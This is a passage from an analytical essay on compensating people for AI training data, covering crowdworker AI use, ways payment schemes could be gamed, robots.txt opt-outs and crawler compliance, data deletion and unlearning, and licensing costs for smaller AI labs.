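Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that it has lost editing is weak. Google introduced AI summaries in the United States in May 2024, months before it did so in Germany and France. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to compare search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the German or French versions of the same articles. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger.

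Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 to write encyclopedia articles and compared them with the real ones. After ChatGPT's release, popular new articles that the model could imitate well did worse than those it couldn't, by about 29,000 views and 7 edits a month, though the gap in edits was not statistically significant at the usual level. Both gaps opened mostly because the articles the model couldn't imitate well gained views and edits.

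New registrations on Wikipedia fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors. The article's author thinks a younger generation's habits matter more than AI. A smaller group is doing more of the work, so the site would suffer more if some of them left.

These findings weaken the case for paying contributors directly. Stack Overflow mostly lost people who asked questions. A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot in seconds won't post the question to earn a small fee, and the post would probably have added little to a model's training. Money could still keep such a site running and reward the people who answer the hard questions that remain.

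### Can payment spoil good motives?

In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (2025), Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that labs and researchers rely too much on money to get good data. They point out that Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source software contain a lot of high-quality unpaid work, while paid marketplaces struggle with careless answers. In their view, pay gradually replaces people's interest in a task. Buyers respond with more money and tighter control, and workers learn to finish as fast as possible.

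Their main evidence is a 1973 experiment on preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children expected a reward for drawing, some got a surprise reward and some got nothing. Once the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one drew much less in their free time than the others. Judges also rated the drawings they had made for the reward slightly lower. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behavior, so the children who drew for a reward came to believe that the reward was why they drew.

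This suggests that a temporary scheme of data payments could be worse than none. If a lab paid forum users for three years and then stopped, some who used to post for free might stop posting. The surprise reward did no harm, and Santy and colleagues suggest recognising contributors afterwards for the same reason. But payments from an annual levy could surprise people only once, because they would expect the next one.

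Studies of adults are more mixed. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) cites a field experiment in which payment reduced volunteers' effort, but also a study of Apache software developers whose motivation survived being paid. According to the review, rewards tend to harm motivation when people feel that the payer is controlling them, and can help it when they feel supported. By that reasoning, giving a Wikipedia editor a grant is less likely to harm motivation than paying for each edit.

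Payment is less likely to erode goodwill in marketplaces where people already work for money. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that 81.86% of online workers named the form of payment as the most important incentive for joining a new long-running study, while 12.04% named variety in the tasks. For these marketplaces, the practical question is whether higher pay produces better work.

In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that Mechanical Turk workers who were paid more per task did more tasks but did them no better. The better-paid workers thought their work was worth more. However, paying for a completed batch produced better work for less money than paying for each piece. In 2015, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality only on tasks where extra effort could make a difference. In a later experiment by Laux and colleagues, a bonus made people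 label images more accurately, and so did clearer instructions.

Paying people improves data when the buyer rewards quality, the worker can control quality, and both know what a good answer looks like. A higher rate alone mainly increases how much work they do.

### What paid workers hand in

Since 2022, workers have been able to have a chatbot write their answers, so a lab that buys human writing may be paying for text it could have generated for almost nothing. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured this in the summer of 2025 with 250 people who answered questions about drones and privacy. They recorded typing, copying and pasting, and flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in longer text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.

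Researchers ran the same five-minute survey, for the same $1.25, on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. They flagged 8% of the people on Prolific and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. Pay can't explain the gap, and neither can workers' ratings, because everyone had an approval rate above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk workers had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

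Earlier studies of paid workers mostly put the share of answers that came from a chatbot between a fifth and a half, though nobody knows for certain which answers did. People in research use chatbots this way too. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey about collecting data from people, nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in part of it, though these numbers come from survey answers and not from training data.

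The flagged answers in Xu and Malkin's survey had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest. They covered more themes but resembled each other more closely. Unflagged respondents asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as flagged ones. A lab that trained on the flagged answers would get a narrower picture of what people think, and would pay more for them if it paid by the word.

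Unpaid sites also receive some AI-written text. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that a growing share of new Wikipedia articles contains it. But paid workers have a reason to use AI that volunteers don't, because they lose the fee if they skip an article they don't feel like writing.

### How people would game the payments

Paying by the word encourages padding, and AI makes padding nearly free. At Doubleword's quoted price, a small open model can rewrite a million tokens for about 37 cents. If a law required labs to pay Kandpal and Raffel's estimate of replacement cost, the contributor would collect $1,600 for those tokens.

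A flat payment per title has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, a 1% levy shared among a short list of books paid $1,036 per book, while a machine-written book of 100,000 tokens would cost less than four cents to produce. The Anthropic settlement avoided this problem because its list was closed and covered only existing books, but a closed list can't encourage anyone to write a new one.

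Paying by the item rewards people for splitting their work into more items, and bonuses create new ways to game the payment. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a project that tests language models in many languages, pays people for exam questions with answers. The rate rises from $0.50 a question for 300–500 questions to $0.60 for 501–800 and $0.70 for 1,201–2,000. If the higher rate applies to the whole batch, the 501st question adds $50.60 to the payment, which gives somebody with 500 good questions a strong incentive to add another, even a bad one.

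*INCLUDE-2.0* pays only $50 per thousand questions after the first 2,000. A person with 4,000 questions would get $1,500 under one name and $2,800 by splitting them between two. There is also a 5% bonus for covering up to two subjects and 10% for more than two, so a single question on a third subject could add $70 to the payment for a batch of 2,000. These tricks would be easy to spot in such a small scheme. A national scheme with millions of contributors would have the same weak points, and the tricks would be much harder to spot. *INCLUDE-2.0* also lets contributors choose co-authorship of the research paper instead of money, which appeals to people who care about their reputation.

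Paying people by measured contribution rewards them for submitting copies. In the earlier Shapley example, Ana and Ben wrote up the same facts about bridges and earned 3 points each, while Carla earned 4 for writing about birds. If Ana submits her text again under a false name, the three bridge texts split the 6 points equally, so Ana collects 4 and Ben drops to 2. If she used ten names, she would collect about 5.5.

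Paying by marginal value removes the reward for copying, but it also lets a copy eliminate the original author's payment. Anyone who posted a paraphrase of Carla's text would cut her payment from 4 to zero. A lab could do this itself by having a model write the paraphrase.

Contributors could also tailor their text to whatever the lab measures. If they learn that the lab scores data by how much the model improves on a set of Python problems, they will write text that resembles those problems. The model's score will rise, but it may be no better at anything else. The lab can keep the test secret and change it often, but then contributors can't check whether the lab scored them fairly.

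### What checking costs

A buyer can reject bad data, but someone has to find it first. Xu and Malkin paid everyone $1.25, including the people they flagged, so each answer that passed their checks cost $1.36 on Prolific and $7.67 on Mechanical Turk. Using a better marketplace was the cheaper fix, and politely asking people on Prolific not to use AI reduced flagged answers there to zero.

Even with copy and paste blocked, an estimated 27.5% or more of people on Mechanical Turk still used AI. In 29.4% of responses, people answered open questions with "yes" or "no" or wrote something unrelated. Software that detects AI-written text is unreliable on short answers. Two human readers did fairly well, but they missed 11 of the people flagged by their recorded behaviour. Odd questions also helped identify AI users. When asked to name a dinner guest, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist,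 compared with one of all the others.

Workers can learn to avoid each of these checks, and some may already have switched off the recording. Recording every keystroke also means watching people closely, and Santy and colleagues blame that kind of control for driving out good motives.

Expert work has to be checked by other experts, which adds to its cost. If a lawyer charges $100 for a model answer and another spends half as long reviewing it at the same rate, the answer costs $150. If the reviewer rejects one in five answers and the lab still pays for them, each accepted answer costs $187.50. Judging creative work is even harder. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports a study in which writers were promised bonuses for quality but all received the same $1, because choosing the better stories would have been subjective.

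Code is much easier to check because a buyer can run it. Gans assumes this kind of perfect checking when working out what a lab would pay for answers, so those results are a best case for most other subjects.

### Which data would get better

Pay is most likely to improve data that wouldn't exist without it and that a buyer can check cheaply. Programming tasks with automatic tests meet both conditions best, followed by maths problems with known answers. Expert answers in law or medicine are also worth paying for, since few experts would write them for nothing, but part of the budget has to go on review. So are recordings of a rarely recorded language, if the buyer knows the speakers or works through a local organisation that does, because an anonymous marketplace would attract fake recordings made with synthetic voices.

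Journalism needs the money, but a lab can't check a news story the way it can check code by running it. It has to rely on the newspaper's editors, who have a reputation to protect whether or not a lab pays. A licence would therefore improve the data mainly by funding more reporting, and a publisher could just as easily spend the money on something else.

For forums and Wikipedia, the safest approach would be to fund servers, software and moderation rather than pay for posts. This would address Gans's worry about sites closing, without giving anyone a reason to post for money. It probably wouldn't bring back the questions that people now ask chatbots.

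No payment can improve the text that labs already hold.

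## Would payment give people real control over how their data is used?

Paying people for their data is different from asking their permission to use it. Anthropic's settlement paid authors for books the company had already copied without permission. Mozilla asks volunteers before adding their recordings to Common Voice, its speech collection, but doesn't pay them.

Kandpal and Raffel point out that labs scrape web pages unless the website's owner objects, so silence counts as consent. They argue that paying contributors would have to change this, because both sides must agree to a transaction. That is true of a sale, but a levy or compulsory licence pays people whether or not they agree to the use of their data.

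| Arrangement | Can a contributor refuse? | Can they set conditions? | Can they withdraw later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned work | Yes | Rarely, because the buyer writes the contract | Usually not |
| Licence sold by a platform, such as Reddit's | Only by not posting | No | They can delete a post, but a trained model keeps what it learned |
| Licence sold by a voluntary collective | Yes, by not joining | Through the organisation | If the contract allows it |
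| Levy or compulsory licence | Only by closing off the work, and in some schemes not even then | No | No |
| Compensation for proven losses | No | No | No, but they can claim money |

Commissioned work gives people the clearest right to refuse, because the data doesn't exist until somebody agrees to make it. Getting permission to use old web pages is much harder. Kandpal and Raffel note that most pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them, so a lab often couldn't identify the author to ask. In practice, the website's operator is the one who can refuse.

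### How website owners say no

The usual way to refuse is through robots.txt, a small file that lists the parts of a site that particular crawlers (programs that copy web pages) should avoid. Website owners have used it since the 1990s to direct search engines. It can name GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, or CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues published an audit of about 14,000 websites whose text appears in three large training collections. In April 2023, almost none of these sites used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. A year later, according to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in those collections and over a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Because robots.txt cannot distinguish commercial training crawlers from those working for archives or researchers, publishers who wanted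 to stop the commercial crawlers often blocked the others too.

Most ordinary websites have not followed. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026 and found an opt-out from AI training on 1.3% of them. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Opt-outs are far more common on popular sites, appearing on 31% of the German sites in the world's top 10,000. *State of Web Access 2026* (Zyte, 2026), from a company that sells scraping tools, reports that 12.7% of top landing pages block AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% block every bot.

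Lawenda also worked out who wrote each opt-out by matching the files against templates that web companies use. The Czech rate is high because of Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. In August or September 2026, Shoptet appears to have added a line to its customers' files opting them out of AI training. That line accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60% of Czech Shoptet shops have the line, and nearly all the others have no line about AI training.

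Few website owners opt out of AI crawling when they have to turn the opt-out on themselves. Only 0.19% of sites built with Squarespace use the platform's setting against AI crawlers, and at most 2.1% of sites behind Cloudflare use its ready-made opt-out file. Fewer than one site in 200 opted out through a file that appeared to be individually written.

These numbers don't measure what the owners want. A Czech shopkeeper may be happy for chatbots to learn about the shop's products, while a photographer on Squarespace may object but never have found the setting. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, which surveyed 203 professional artists, found that many wanted tools to block AI crawlers but lacked the knowledge, or the control over their own site, to use them. EU law requires a lab to respect an opt-out that its software can read, but according to Lawenda, it is still legally unsettled whether a default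 chosen by a hosting company counts as the rights holder's own decision.

### Do crawlers obey?

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one test in which the major AI crawlers generally followed it, and another in which compliance was only moderate, partly because some scrapers impersonate better-known ones.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt had put off limits, about four times the earlier rate. By the fourth quarter it was 30%, Digiday reports. TollBit sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, so it benefits when publishers worry about this. It also counts every such request as a violation, whether or not the bot's operator has promised to follow robots.txt.

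Much of the disagreement is about bots that fetch a page because someone has just asked a chatbot a question. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to these visits because a person started them, and Perplexity takes the same position. Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT's page fetcher reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt, according to TollBit figures reported by PPC Land. These visits supply answers rather than training data, so they are weak evidence about whether labs train on pages whose owners have refused.

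Refusing AI crawlers can also reduce a site's traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked them lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The choice is harder when a company uses one crawler for several purposes. This matters especially for Google, which sends about 88% of the visitors that websites get by referral, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. They complain that Google's crawler collects pages for search and AI together, so a site can't easily refuse one and keep the other.

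### Charging at the door

Cloudflare can block crawlers, which a text file can't do, because its network handles the traffic of more than 20% of websites. In 2025 it promoted Pay Per Crawl, which lets crawlers past the block for a fee per page. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025), the site's owner sets the price and chooses which crawlers have to pay it. The crawler and the site exchange the price in the header of the request. If the crawler accepts, it gets the page and Cloudflare passes the payment to the owner.

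Charging crawlers for each page requires owners' real consent, because they can refuse access and a crawler that won't pay gets nothing. But the price covers only one delivery of the page. A lab that paid a cent for an article could train on it fifteen times, have a model rewrite it in four formats and use it in next year's model without paying more. A crawler that came back every day to check for changes, however, would pay every day. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy gives this mismatch as the reason Cloudflare switched to paying owners when their content is used in answers.

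The replacement, Pay Per Use, was in beta by October, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026). It doesn't cover training, and it pays publishers for the uses that buyers report. Payment therefore follows use more closely, but the owner now depends on buyers to report honestly.

Alongside the payments, Cloudflare has been building controls on how content is used. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) explains that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, for websites new to its network. Owners can also state whether a bot may keep nothing, quote and link, or reproduce a page in full. A bot that abuses these signals loses its "Verified" status and its access to sites across the network, a penalty that a blogger could not threaten alone.

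None of these systems asks the person who wrote the page, unless that person also runs the site.

### How little people ask for

Where contributors do get to choose, their decision depends on both the money and how the choice is presented. In 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein published an experiment with gift cards at a shopping mall. A $10 card was anonymous, while a $12 card let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Among people who were given one card and could swap it for the other, 52% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but fewer than 10% of those who started with the $12 card switched to the anonymous one.

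Everyone had the same two options, which differed by $2. Taken at face value, the first group's choices imply that about half of shoppers valued their privacy at $2 or more, while the second group's imply that hardly any did.

In a survey published in 2019, Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein asked 2,416 Americans about the value of their data. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep it private but wanted $80 a month to give it up. The questions were hypothetical, and it's easy to name a high price when nobody will pay it. In a 2013 study, Spanish web users bidding in real auctions valued items from their browsing history at about €7.

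The law therefore partly sets the price of data when it decides who starts with the right to it. If labs may train on everything unless contributors opt out, most people will stay in, just as most Squarespace users do. If a lab has to buy permission first, the same people will put a higher price on their data. We can't tell from either price what they "really" want, and other people's sharing may already have made their own refusal nearly pointless.

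### Who says yes

People ask for more money for data they would rather hide. In a 2005 study, Bernardo Huberman, Eytan Adar and Leslie Fine ran an auction in which people bid the payment they would need to reveal their weight to the group. Heavier-than-average people tended to ask for more. A buyer who offers everyone the same amount will therefore get too many people with unremarkable data.

Suppose a company wants voice recordings to train a system that detects a stigmatised illness, and one person in ten has it. The company offers $20. Half of the healthy people accept, but only a tenth of the ill ones do. Out of 1,000 people, it gets recordings from 450 healthy people and 10 ill ones, so the illness appears in about 2% of its data instead of 10%. The company can give the ten ill people's recordings more weight in training, but it will still know very little about how the illness varies.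 Paying more to people who say they are ill would help, but it would also attract people who pretend to be.

Poorer people are also more likely to sell, since the same sum matters more to them. In an experiment by Avinash Collis and colleagues, people with low incomes asked for less for their social media data than others did. The welding apprentice in Chicago who sold phone calls for $0.50 a minute, one of the contributors PYMNTS describes, earned $30 an hour. That is twice what the Nigerian medical student gets for filming chores, but very little to a lawyer who can make $400 an hour writing model answers. A voice assistant trained on such calls would learn from many apprentices and few lawyers. Arguably that corrects for data that has mostly come from richer people, but it also means that the people who give up their privacy are those who most need the money.

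Refusals also skew web text. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If labs obey these blocks and don't pay for access, they get misinformation sites for free and lose many reputable ones. A levy avoids this problem because nobody can refuse to have their data used.

### Selling your phone calls

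Neon, an American app launched in September 2025, offered to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, which it would sell to AI companies. According to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025), Neon promised hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year. It argued that companies already know everything about you, so you might as well get paid. At the apprentice's rate, earning $1,000 a year takes about five and a half minutes of calls a day. Within days Neon was the second most popular free app in Apple's US store, with more than 75,000 downloads in a single day.

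Neon recorded both sides of a call only if both people had the app. Otherwise it recorded only its own user, and the other person was not paid and perhaps not told. But one side of a conversation can still reveal private information about the other person. If a woman sells a recording in which she says, "I'm so sorry, Dad, when do you start chemotherapy?", she also sells information about her father's illness. Certo Software's *Viral Call Recording App Neon Pulled After Massive Data Breach* mentions doubts about whether the app's recording was legal in states where everyone on a call has to consent.

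Reporters at TechCrunch found that anyone with a Neon account could access other users' data. The exposed data included recordings, transcripts and the phone numbers of people that users had called (Techlomedia, 2025). The people called had agreed to nothing, and a buyer's contract with Neon would not have protected them. Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down. His email to users presented the pause as a privacy measure and left out the security failure, according to iDrop News' *This Popular Call Recording App Wasn't Just Selling Your Data*. Users therefore lacked information they needed to reconsider their decision.

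Larger companies now run similar programmes. DoorDash, a delivery company, launched an app in March 2026 that pays its couriers to film chores, record conversations in several languages and scan shops and other businesses. Uber has a programme in 30 countries. Footage of a kitchen can include a flatmate, and a recorded conversation always includes someone else. A company can ask that person to sign as well, and share the fee, but this takes time on a job that pays a few dollars.

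Paid contributors often don't have much control either. PYMNTS reports that their contracts often grant a licence they can't revoke. None of the workers *MIT Technology Review* interviewed knew how the company would store their data or which robotics firms would get it. Some asked whether they could have it deleted, but Micro1, the company that buys the Nigerian student's footage, wouldn't comment on whether it honours those requests.

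### Taking it back

Even a company that wanted to honour requests to delete data could do so only in part. It can delete a video file in seconds, but it can't simply delete the video's influence on a model already trained on it, because that training made tiny changes to billions of parameters that also reflect the rest of the training data.

The reliable way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to train the model again without it. At the computing prices used earlier, a run with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would cost about $180 million, so no lab will do it for one person. Some researchers have proposed splitting the training data among many smaller models, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them, but smaller models trained on less data tend to be worse.

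The approach that takes less computing is "unlearning", in which a developer adjusts a finished model until it stops reproducing the unwanted material. It often hides knowledge instead of removing it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models that had undergone unlearning meant to preserve their other abilities. On average the models retained 21% of what they were supposed to forget. That rose to 83% after the researchers rounded off the models' parameters, a routine step that reduces the memory and computing needed to run a model.

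An author also can't tell from the outside whether a lab has removed their book from a large model, because one book changes the model so little. A chatbot may still describe the plot from reviews it was trained on. If a model has rewritten the book as training text for other models, removing the original from the first model doesn't affect the others.

Regulators can order a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The threat is a strong deterrent for a small firm whose one system was built with misused data. But it seems very unlikely that a regulator would order the deletion of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users just because some contributors had changed their minds.

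A more realistic right of withdrawal would apply to the next model. Labs replace their models often, and leaving a file out of a future training set takes almost no effort. The contributor would have to accept that the file will still influence the current model until the lab retires it.

### What an intermediary can hold a lab to

An organisation that represents thousands of contributors can negotiate and enforce limits on how their data is used, which somebody selling one recording can't do alone. It could license the data for one named model, or for three years, after which the lab would have to renew the licence or retire the model. It could pay an auditor to check the lab's training records. It might have the lab train on the organisation's own computers so that no copy of the data leaves, although the finished model would still contain what it learned. Bargaining groups have begun to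 ask for limits on use as well as money, and a lab that expects to come back for more data has a reason to keep to the terms.

Weiss and colleagues, who work for Cloudflare, say that publishers who used the blocks it sells got better licensing deals because blocking made their content scarce. They give no figures comparing publishers who blocked with publishers who didn't, but the claim is plausible, at least for material that labs can't find elsewhere.

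The contributor's control then depends on whom the intermediary answers to. Shoptet refused AI training on behalf of thousands of shops and Reddit agreed to it on behalf of its users, both without having to ask them first. Cloudflare works for website owners, but nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers. A trust with a legal duty to its contributors would have fewer conflicts of interest. It would also need to let members leave and withdraw their data from the next licence. That option matters more than a slightly higher fee to someone who objects to a particular use.

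## Would having to pay shut out smaller developers?

An intermediary strong enough to hold a large lab to its terms can also ask for more than a small lab can pay. Whether that keeps small labs out of the market depends a good deal on the form of payment.

Suppose two labs each sell a chatbot for $20 a month. One has 40 million subscribers and the other has 500,000, and both need a data licence that costs $100 million a year. The licence would cost the large lab $2.50 a year per subscriber and the small one $200, which is most of the $240 that a subscriber pays. If both labs paid 5% of revenue instead, each would owe $12 a year per subscriber, or $480 million for the large lab and $6 million for the small one.

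Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties for this reason. A lab would pay as it earned revenue, and contributors would earn more if the model did well. But a percentage can still take a larger share of a small lab's margin. If a small lab keeps 10 cents of each dollar after its running costs and a large one keeps 40, a 5% royalty takes half of the small lab's margin and an eighth of the large lab's. A minimum payment would also bring back a fixed cost.

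### Who could afford the full bill

Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of paying people to write the training text from scratch with the annual revenue of ten organisations that had recently trained large models. The text would have cost more than 10% of a year's revenue for eight of the organisations, including three for which it would have cost more than the whole year's revenue. Kandpal and Raffel concluded that only the wealthiest companies could still train leading models if they had to pay even the low rates assumed in the comparison.

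Revenues have risen a lot since then. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At the same price of about $1,600 per million tokens, 15 trillion tokens of text would cost $24 billion.

| Company | Revenue a year | $24 billion as a share of revenue |
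|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2024 | $350 billion | 7% |
| OpenAI, at its pace in the third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI, at its pace a year earlier | about $14 billion | about 170% |
| A lab with $500 million in sales | $500 million | 4,800% |

OpenAI could not pay before, but now it just about can. The same text can serve several generations of models, so it could spread the cost over three years at $8 billion a year, a fifth of its revenue. It would need investors' money, because it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in that same quarter. Nothing has changed for the lab with $500 million in sales. Kandpal and Raffel's conclusion therefore still holds for small labs, and the largest companies have pulled further ahead of them.

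The $24 billion estimate is based on the assumption that labs have already used nearly all of the public web. Kandpal and Raffel cite an estimate that training sets were doubling in size every eight months. If that had continued from January 2025 to December 2026, both the sets and the bill would have grown about sevenfold, cancelling most of the benefit of OpenAI's growth.

Current spending on training data is too small to be what keeps new developers out. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of four options for copyright law, puts worldwide revenue from AI training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI in 2024.

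### A price per token hits small models hardest

Even a fairly low price could matter to developers of small models. Training a small model on a token takes little computing, but the token would cost the same whatever the model's size. Kandpal and Raffel note that developers have come to favour training on more text over building bigger models, because scraped text is almost free and a smaller model is cheaper to run. In 2024, for example, Meta trained a Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens.

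The table adds a price of $10 per million tokens, using the same chip prices as before.

| Parameters | Computing for 15 trillion tokens | Text | Text compared with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $1.4 million | $150 million | about 100 times as much |
| 70 billion | $12.6 million | $150 million | 12 times as much |
| 1 trillion | $180 million | $150 million | slightly less |

The developer of the smallest model would buy a fraction of the text and train on it repeatedly, which would make the model worse. The developer of the largest model would roughly double the cost of its final training run, which is only part of what it spends.

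The high fixed access fee that Farboodi and colleagues propose would also be hard for small labs to afford, unless the intermediary scaled it to each lab's revenue.

### Companies that already hold the data

A price on training data would affect only the companies that have to buy it. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, where programmers store code. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026, owns the social network X. All of them can write terms of service that let them train on what their users post.

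The European Commission is investigating Google for possible anticompetitive conduct. According to the Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use them for purposes that include training generative AI, and Google doesn't pay them for this. YouTube's rules also bar rival developers from training on the same videos. Sinico (2025), in *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*, quotes Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president, on the worry that Google may be "placing rival AI models developers at a disadvantage".

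The Commission announced the case in December 2025 and has no legal deadline to finish it. The case also covers Google's use of publishers' articles in its AI summaries, which publishers can't refuse without risking their place in search results. Five French publisher groups added evidence on the summaries in October 2026, and Google could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

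Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, argue that the cost of negotiating over data has helped the big platforms, which avoid it by offering a free service in exchange for data. Most of the team work for OpenMined, a foundation that builds tools for using data without handing it over, so they have an interest in promoting such tools. Still, the point follows from how the platforms operate. A law that made labs pay for what they copy from others but not for what their own users post would raise costs for everyone except the companies with the most users.

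Owning a platform gives a developer a bigger advantage with some types of data than with others. Ordinary posts have plenty of substitutes, so a lab without a social network can still train a model to write. YouTube's video archive has no close equivalent, and a small company that wants to train a video model can't build a comparable archive. A levy on revenue would at least charge Google the same rate as its rivals, provided the levy covered models that Google runs inside its own products.

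### Paying to keep rivals out

One lab's use of data doesn't stop another lab from using it, so a publisher can sell the same archive to any number of labs. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most licences are non-exclusive and that exclusive ones cost more, citing News Corp's contract with OpenAI as an example.

An exclusive licence can be the best choice for the seller and the buyer but bad for everyone else. Suppose a publisher's archive is worth $30 million to a large lab and $8 million to each of five small ones. Selling to all six brings in at most $70 million. But if competition from small labs that had the archive would cost the large lab $50 million in profit, the large lab would pay up to $80 million for exclusive access. The publisher can then make more by selling only to the large lab, which leaves the small labs without the archive and customers with less competition.

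In both the EU and the United States, competition law usually allows exclusive contracts unless they shut rivals out of a substantial part of a market. An exclusive license to one newspaper's archive would rarely do that, because a rival could license another newspaper's. Exclusive rights to most recordings in a language, or to the leading journals in a branch of medicine, might shut rivals out.

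Those are also the fields where contributors could bargain together most effectively. If legislators gave such groups a safe harbor from antitrust law, they could require the groups in return to license every lab on the same terms. The music-licensing organizations ASCAP and BMI already work in a similar way under court-supervised agreements. Equal terms would suit contributors too, because they have a reason to want small labs to survive. The UK government points out that rights holders have less power to negotiate where a few large developers dominate.

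### Paperwork and lawsuits

Some licensing costs are as high for a small developer as for a large one. A lab that needs 2,000 licences and spends $20,000 on lawyers for each will spend $40 million before it pays for any data. The UK government expects such burdens to be prohibitive for small and medium-sized companies. A developer that buys a ready-made dataset would also have to check that every item in it was properly licensed, which could cost more than the dataset is worth.

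So far, the licensing market has mostly involved big companies. The UK government cites about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the content's owner had a British parent company. Four American AI companies made all of them. Open Future concludes that separate licences leave out both smaller developers and individual creators.

Lawsuits put smaller developers at an even greater disadvantage. Anthropic could pay its piracy settlement and stay in business. The ordinary minimum in statutory damages for the books in that case would be about $362 million, regardless of the defendant's size. Ross Intelligence, the start-up that copied Westlaw's headnotes, shut down years before the appeals court ruled against it. Its founders said the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money.

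The current system therefore has its own barrier to entry, the risk of a legal claim that a small company can't survive. A levy or a blanket licence would replace that risk with a known cost. A small lab could be better off paying that cost than using free text it isn't sure it's allowed to use.

### How even is the field now?

The companies with the strongest models are still among the richest, even though free scraping was supposed to give everyone the same raw material. This fits Vincent and colleagues' argument that the value of public information goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it, which would mean that free data helps the largest labs most.

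Computing costs support the same conclusion. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra each cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that the cost of a leading model was doubling every nine months, a sixteenfold rise in three years without any payment for data. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, US Federal Trade Commission staff were mainly concerned about access to computing power and engineers, and about the cost of switching between clouds.

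A lab that can't afford the computing for a training run is shut out whatever the data costs. Having to pay for data would also shut out labs, including universities and non-profits, that can afford the computing but not the text as well. There may not be many of these labs at the leading edge, but there are a lot more among developers of smaller models.

A licensing market can also let in companies that couldn't get the data they needed by scraping for free. Much of the most useful material sits behind logins, where a start-up can't scrape it. Data priced by the item is within a small budget. At the rates Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report, 10,000 indie music tracks cost €3,000 to €20,000, and 1,000 hours of video footage cost $60,000 to $240,000. According to the UK government, many companies that build narrow tools already license their data or use their own.

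Having to pay can also shut out smaller developers, as it has at Reddit. Reddit used to let anyone's crawlers copy its pages, and now it sells permission to companies such as Google. Small labs that had free access now have none. A market helps small buyers when sellers offer small quantities, and Reddit has little reason to do that.

British law generally requires permission to copy works for commercial training. British companies' share of the world's notable AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to around 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. The UK government thinks copyright is probably one barrier, but says that the supply of computing power and the price of energy may also explain the fall. These figures don't show how much of the fall, if any, is due to copyright.

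### Ways around the bill

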